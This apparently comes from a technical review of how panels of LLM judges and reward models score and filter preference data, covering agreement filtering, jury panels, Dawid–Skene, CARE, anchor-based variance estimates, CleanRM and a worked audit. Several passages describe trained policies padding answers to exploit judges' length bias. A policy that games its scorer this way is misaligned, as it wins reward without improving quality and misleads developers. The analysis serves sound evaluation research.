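Averaging two judges gave a worse result than using the better one alone. Dropping responses the judges disagreed on added 4.0 points for one pair of judges, though it removed only about 5% of responses, and 3.4 points for the other pair. The best policy was trained using GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the test, but that policy still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

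The gains look fragile, however. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair gave these results:

| Threshold τ | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 2% of responses lowered the score by four points, while dropping 5% raised it by almost two. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the filtering itself, and the paper describes repeated runs only for the science test. The researchers also chose the threshold on prompts from the same benchmark that they used for the main result. When they dropped disputed responses but used whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 0.295, lower than with either judge alone.

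On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference isn't significant over five training runs. They also tested only one policy model and two subjects.

The paper notes that the method can't remove biases both judges share, and a preference for long responses may be one of these. After training with DeepSeek as the only judge, 76% of responses reached a cap of 4,000 characters, and with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge 43% did, compared with 4% before training. The rule can also discard a useful warning. If one judge correctly gives a dangerous medical answer a low rating and the other rates it highly, the policy will get no penalty for the answer because the ratings differ widely.

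## Making scorers less alike and checking a filter

A developer can try to reduce the errors a panel shares by choosing less similar scorers or by combining their scores in a way that accounts for common causes of error. The developer needs evidence from outside the panel to find out how many shared errors remain.

### Choosing a more varied panel

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for mixed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual LLM judge, with three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then marked the model's answer right or wrong, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.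 The second row is the average of the three members' separate scores.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at less than a seventh of the cost. It also beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03. But it beat its best member by at most 0.014, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than Haiku alone.

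This mostly reconciles the result with later, less favorable ones. Kohli compared a panel of nine judges with its best member, which is a much harder test than comparing a panel with an outside model. A panel tends to beat its typical member, but shared errors keep it from doing much better than its best one. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline here. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The judges also had a reference answer to check against, which scorers of preference pairs usually lack.

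A mixed panel helps against self-preference. On one dataset, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. The panel's scores differed less from human scores, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

The best panel member also varied by dataset, with Haiku best on two and Command R best on TriviaQA. A developer with no labelled data can't tell which scorer is best, so a mixed panel is a sensible hedge.

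### Estimating reliability from the votes alone

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight observers by their reliability without knowing any correct answers. Applied to a panel, it works like this:

1. Guess the correct label of each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each scorer's votes with these guesses to estimate its error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to scorers with low error rates.
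4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives an accuracy of 90% for scorer A and 60% for each of scorers B and C. If B and C both disagree with A, A's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for its choice, and the other two votes give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against it. The combined odds that A's choice is right are 9 / 2.25 = 4 to 1, even though the majority chose differently.

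Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the scorers err independently. If five scorers are each 75% accurate but three of them always vote alike, those three decide every majority vote, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100%. The two independent scorers agree with them on only 62.5% of pairs, so step 2 greatly underestimates their accuracy. Step 3 then ignores the independent scorers, and the labels never change. The final labels are 75% accurate, whereas counting the three identical scorers as one vote would give 84.4%.

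Dawid–Skene has had mixed results in tests on real judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain majority vote on six datasets. It did better on three and worse on three, including one where it scored 55.1% against the majority vote's 70.1%. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene made little difference.

### Modelling the hidden causes

CARE is Zhao and colleagues' own method, and it tries to model what makes judges err together. It treats each score as a product of the response's true quality, hidden causes that affect many judges (such as length) and direct links between particular judges. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, has three steps:

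1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Its entries show how closely two judges are still related after allowing for all the others.
2. Split this matrix into S − L. S is mostly zeros and captures links between particular judges. L consists of a few broad patterns and captures the hidden causes.
3. Treat the strongest pattern in L as quality and the rest as distortions, and weight the judges accordingly.

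CARE-Tensor, the other version, sorts the judges into three groups whose scores should be independent once the hidden causes are held fixed. It estimates the typical scores of good and bad responses, with and without a distortion, from how scores vary together across the three groups.

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't separate quality from shared error, so CARE has to assume something about the errors. Its crucial assumption, made in step 3, is that quality influences the judges more than anything else does. If a panel responds more strongly to padding than to quality, CARE-SVD will mistake padding for quality. Zhao and colleagues simulated a case like this, and CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the distortion grew. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but they had given it the correct groups and a small labelled set for identifying which component was quality.

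On real preference data, with panels of small models (up to 14 billion parameters), the methods chose the better response this often:

| Dataset | Majority | Mean | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
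| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain mean on all five datasets, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. CARE-SVD did worse than the mean on three of them, so a developer would need labels to know which version to trust. The paper's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to majority voting on a separate rating task. Relative to the plain mean, the reduction on that task was 9%.

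The comparison also favours CARE somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings on 15% of the data, while the mean has no settings to tune. They did not report how the best single judge performed. In Afrin and Shihab's small test on maths answers, CARE was no better than the mean.

CARE may be more useful for identifying which scorers share a bias. In one experiment, the researchers added two simple programs to a panel, one of which responded to length. CARE found a hidden pattern in which that program had a weight of 0.74 and Gemma 3 1B had 0.60, while the other language models had weights near zero or slightly negative. A developer could also add a length counter to a panel of reward models to see which models' scores vary with length.

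### Answer checks, code tests and human labels

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or check code by running tests. These checks don't reward padding, flattery or a confident tone, so they can expose mistakes that every scorer makes. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses this kind of check to test the strictest agreement rule, in which a committee of LLM judges accepts a database query only if all of them approve it. Running the query shows whether they were right.

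Automatic checks make their own mistakes. Verga and colleagues tested a program that looked for the reference answer in the response. On Natural Questions, it agreed with people less than any panel member did (its kappa was 0.651), partly because it rejected dates in Canadian or British formats. A check can also be too hard to be informative. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a small model failed every set of coding tests, so the results couldn't separate its better answers from its worse ones.

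Many prompts have no checkable answer, so a small set of careful human labels has to serve instead. These labels can help to choose scorers, correct the training data or audit the filter. They can also be used to train a scorer, as with Skywork's gold model.

### Using two anchors

An anchor's own errors make a panel look worse than it is. Let ē be the panel's average error on a response, leaving out any constant for the prompt, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of two anchors. A developer can't observe ē, only the gaps between the panel's score and each anchor, which are ē − η₁ and ē − η₂. If the anchor's errors are independent of the panel's, the variance of the first gap is

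Var(ē) + Var(η₁)

Afrin and Shihab remove the second term by taking the covariance of the two gaps instead:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

With two anchors, each anchor's noise appears in only one gap, so it doesn't inflate the variance estimate. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1.0 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

The anchors' errors must be independent of each other and of the panel's. If the panel and both anchors give padded answers the same undeserved bonus, the bonus cancels in both gaps and the estimate leaves it out. Two reward models are therefore a poor choice of anchors, even if they come from different companies. Afrin and Shihab consider an exact check and a held-out judge more credible, because the two work differently.

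An estimate from a sample can be too low, so Afrin and Shihab add a safety margin to get a guaranteed upper limit on the variance:

margin = C₁C₂ × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of pairs of responses in the sample, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. C₁ and C₂ are the most that the panel's gap from each anchor can differ between two responses. If all scores run from 0 to 1, both are 2.

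They tried this on maths problems, with an exact answer check as one anchor and a Llama-based reward model as the other. With 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the margin was 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically only 0.017. The margin was so large that the guarantee added nothing to what they already knew from the range of the scores. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. A smaller sample can still give a useful estimate, but not a useful guarantee.

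### Learning from a few clean labels

A developer can also use clean labels to correct noisy ones during training. CleanRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, does this for single responses labelled good or bad. It estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response got a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad response got a "good" label.

A small neural network predicts these rates, and CleanRM uses them to estimate the true labels from the noisy ones. It then matches the corrected examples with the clean ones so that the total difference in labels and text meaning is as small as possible. Training adjusts the network to reduce this difference.

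The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the response is good and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. For a response labelled "good", CleanRM uses

[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, this is 1.29ℓ₁ − 0.29ℓ₀. A matching formula applies to responses labelled "bad". For a truly good response, which gets a "good" label 80% of the time, the two formulas average to exactly ℓ₁, the loss on a clean label. This equality holds only if the estimated error rates are right.

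Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and corrupted the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. R² is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
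| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best other method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of CleanRM's gain came from estimating a separate error rate for each response. Clean labels alone were not enough, since the best other method that used them barely beat the best method without them. Policies trained with CleanRM's reward model were also safer. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, a Qwen3-8B policy scored 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with the next-best method and 0.665 with no correction.

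However, the "clean" labels were the datasets' original labels, and those in UltraFeedback came from a language model. The experiment shows that CleanRM can undo artificial noise, but it doesn't show that CleanRM can remove a bias the original labellers had. CleanRM also doesn't handle preference pairs yet, and Pan and colleagues did not try it on panel-filtered labels.

### Sending disputed pairs to people

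A developer can have people label the pairs on which models disagree instead of dropping them. The idea is that a reward model should learn more from these pairs than from pairs on which the models already agree.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no such benefit. They trained panels of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. At each step, they drew 16 random pairs and revealed the human label for one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement did no better than choosing at random. Choosing the pair for which the panel's combined prediction was least certain did no better either, perhaps because people's judgements on near ties are mostly noise.

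To find out why, Gleave and Irving used a reward model trained on all the human data as a stand-in for the truth. A panel's disagreement was only weakly related to its error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. All the members came from the same pretrained model, which probably made them too similar, so a more varied panel might do better. The study covered only summaries, and earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games found that disagreement helped in about three-quarters of tasks.

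The newer evidence is weak. Afrin and Shihab trained a small Qwen model with DPO on either the prompts with the most disagreement or random prompts. The disagreement version scored higher in all three pairs of training runs, by 0.023 on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. With only three pairs, their exact test could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.25. The panel also labelled the responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful human labels are.

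Even if this approach works, it leaves unanimous mistakes unchecked. In the earlier example of three scorers that share a verdict on 40% of 1,000 pairs, perfect human labels for all 337 disputed pairs would still leave about 109 unanimous mistakes in the data. People therefore also need to check some of the pairs on which the scorers agree.

### A worked audit

Suppose a filter keeps 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. To audit it, the developer randomly samples 300 of the kept pairs and 150 of the dropped ones. Several people judge each pair, with the two responses in random order and the label and the panel's scores hidden. They should be able to check facts and run code.

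Say their verdict matches the label on 270 of the 300 kept pairs, or 90%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. Between about 400 and 800 of the 6,000 kept labels are therefore probably wrong by the annotators' standard.

If 90 of the 150 dropped pairs checked had correct labels (60%, give or take 8 points), the filter discarded about 2,400 correct labels along with 1,600 wrong ones. It raised the share of correct labels from 78% to 90% but lost almost a third of the correct labels.

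An average of 90% can hide a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab recommend splitting results by features such as response length, task and the panel's initial score. A breakdown by length might look like this:

| Chosen response | Kept pairs checked | Labels that match | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer | 150 | 84% | 77–89% |
| Similar length | 100 | 95% | 89–98% |
| Much shorter | 50 | 98% | 90–100% |

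The 11-point gap between the first two rows is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that the panel approves padded answers. The developer should also compare the correct labels in the kept pairs with those in the dropped pairs. If most of the correct labels that favour a shorter response are in the dropped pairs, the filter is biasing the data towards longer responses even where the labels are correct.

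Measuring individual topics usually takes a larger sample. With 30 pairs on a topic, the margin of error around a rate of 90% is about 11 points. The developer can label extra pairs on the topics that matter most, then weight each topic by its true share when calculating the overall figure. Choosing the topics in advance is best, because among 20 topics one or two will probably look bad by chance.

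The last step is to compare the panel with its best single scorer, which the developer should identify using other labelled pairs. That scorer also keeps 6,000 pairs, the ones on which it supports the label by the largest margins. Suppose the panel kept 5,000 of the same pairs. These count equally for both filters, so people only need to judge samples from the 1,000 pairs that only the panel kept and the 1,000 that only the single scorer kept.

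If 80% of 200 labels kept only by the panel are correct, and 85% of 200 kept only by the single scorer, the single scorer leads by 5 points on these pairs. Its lead over all 6,000 pairs is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Checking two separate random samples of 300 would take more labels and give a wider margin of 4.8 points. A result like this gives the developer no reason to pay for the rest of the panel.
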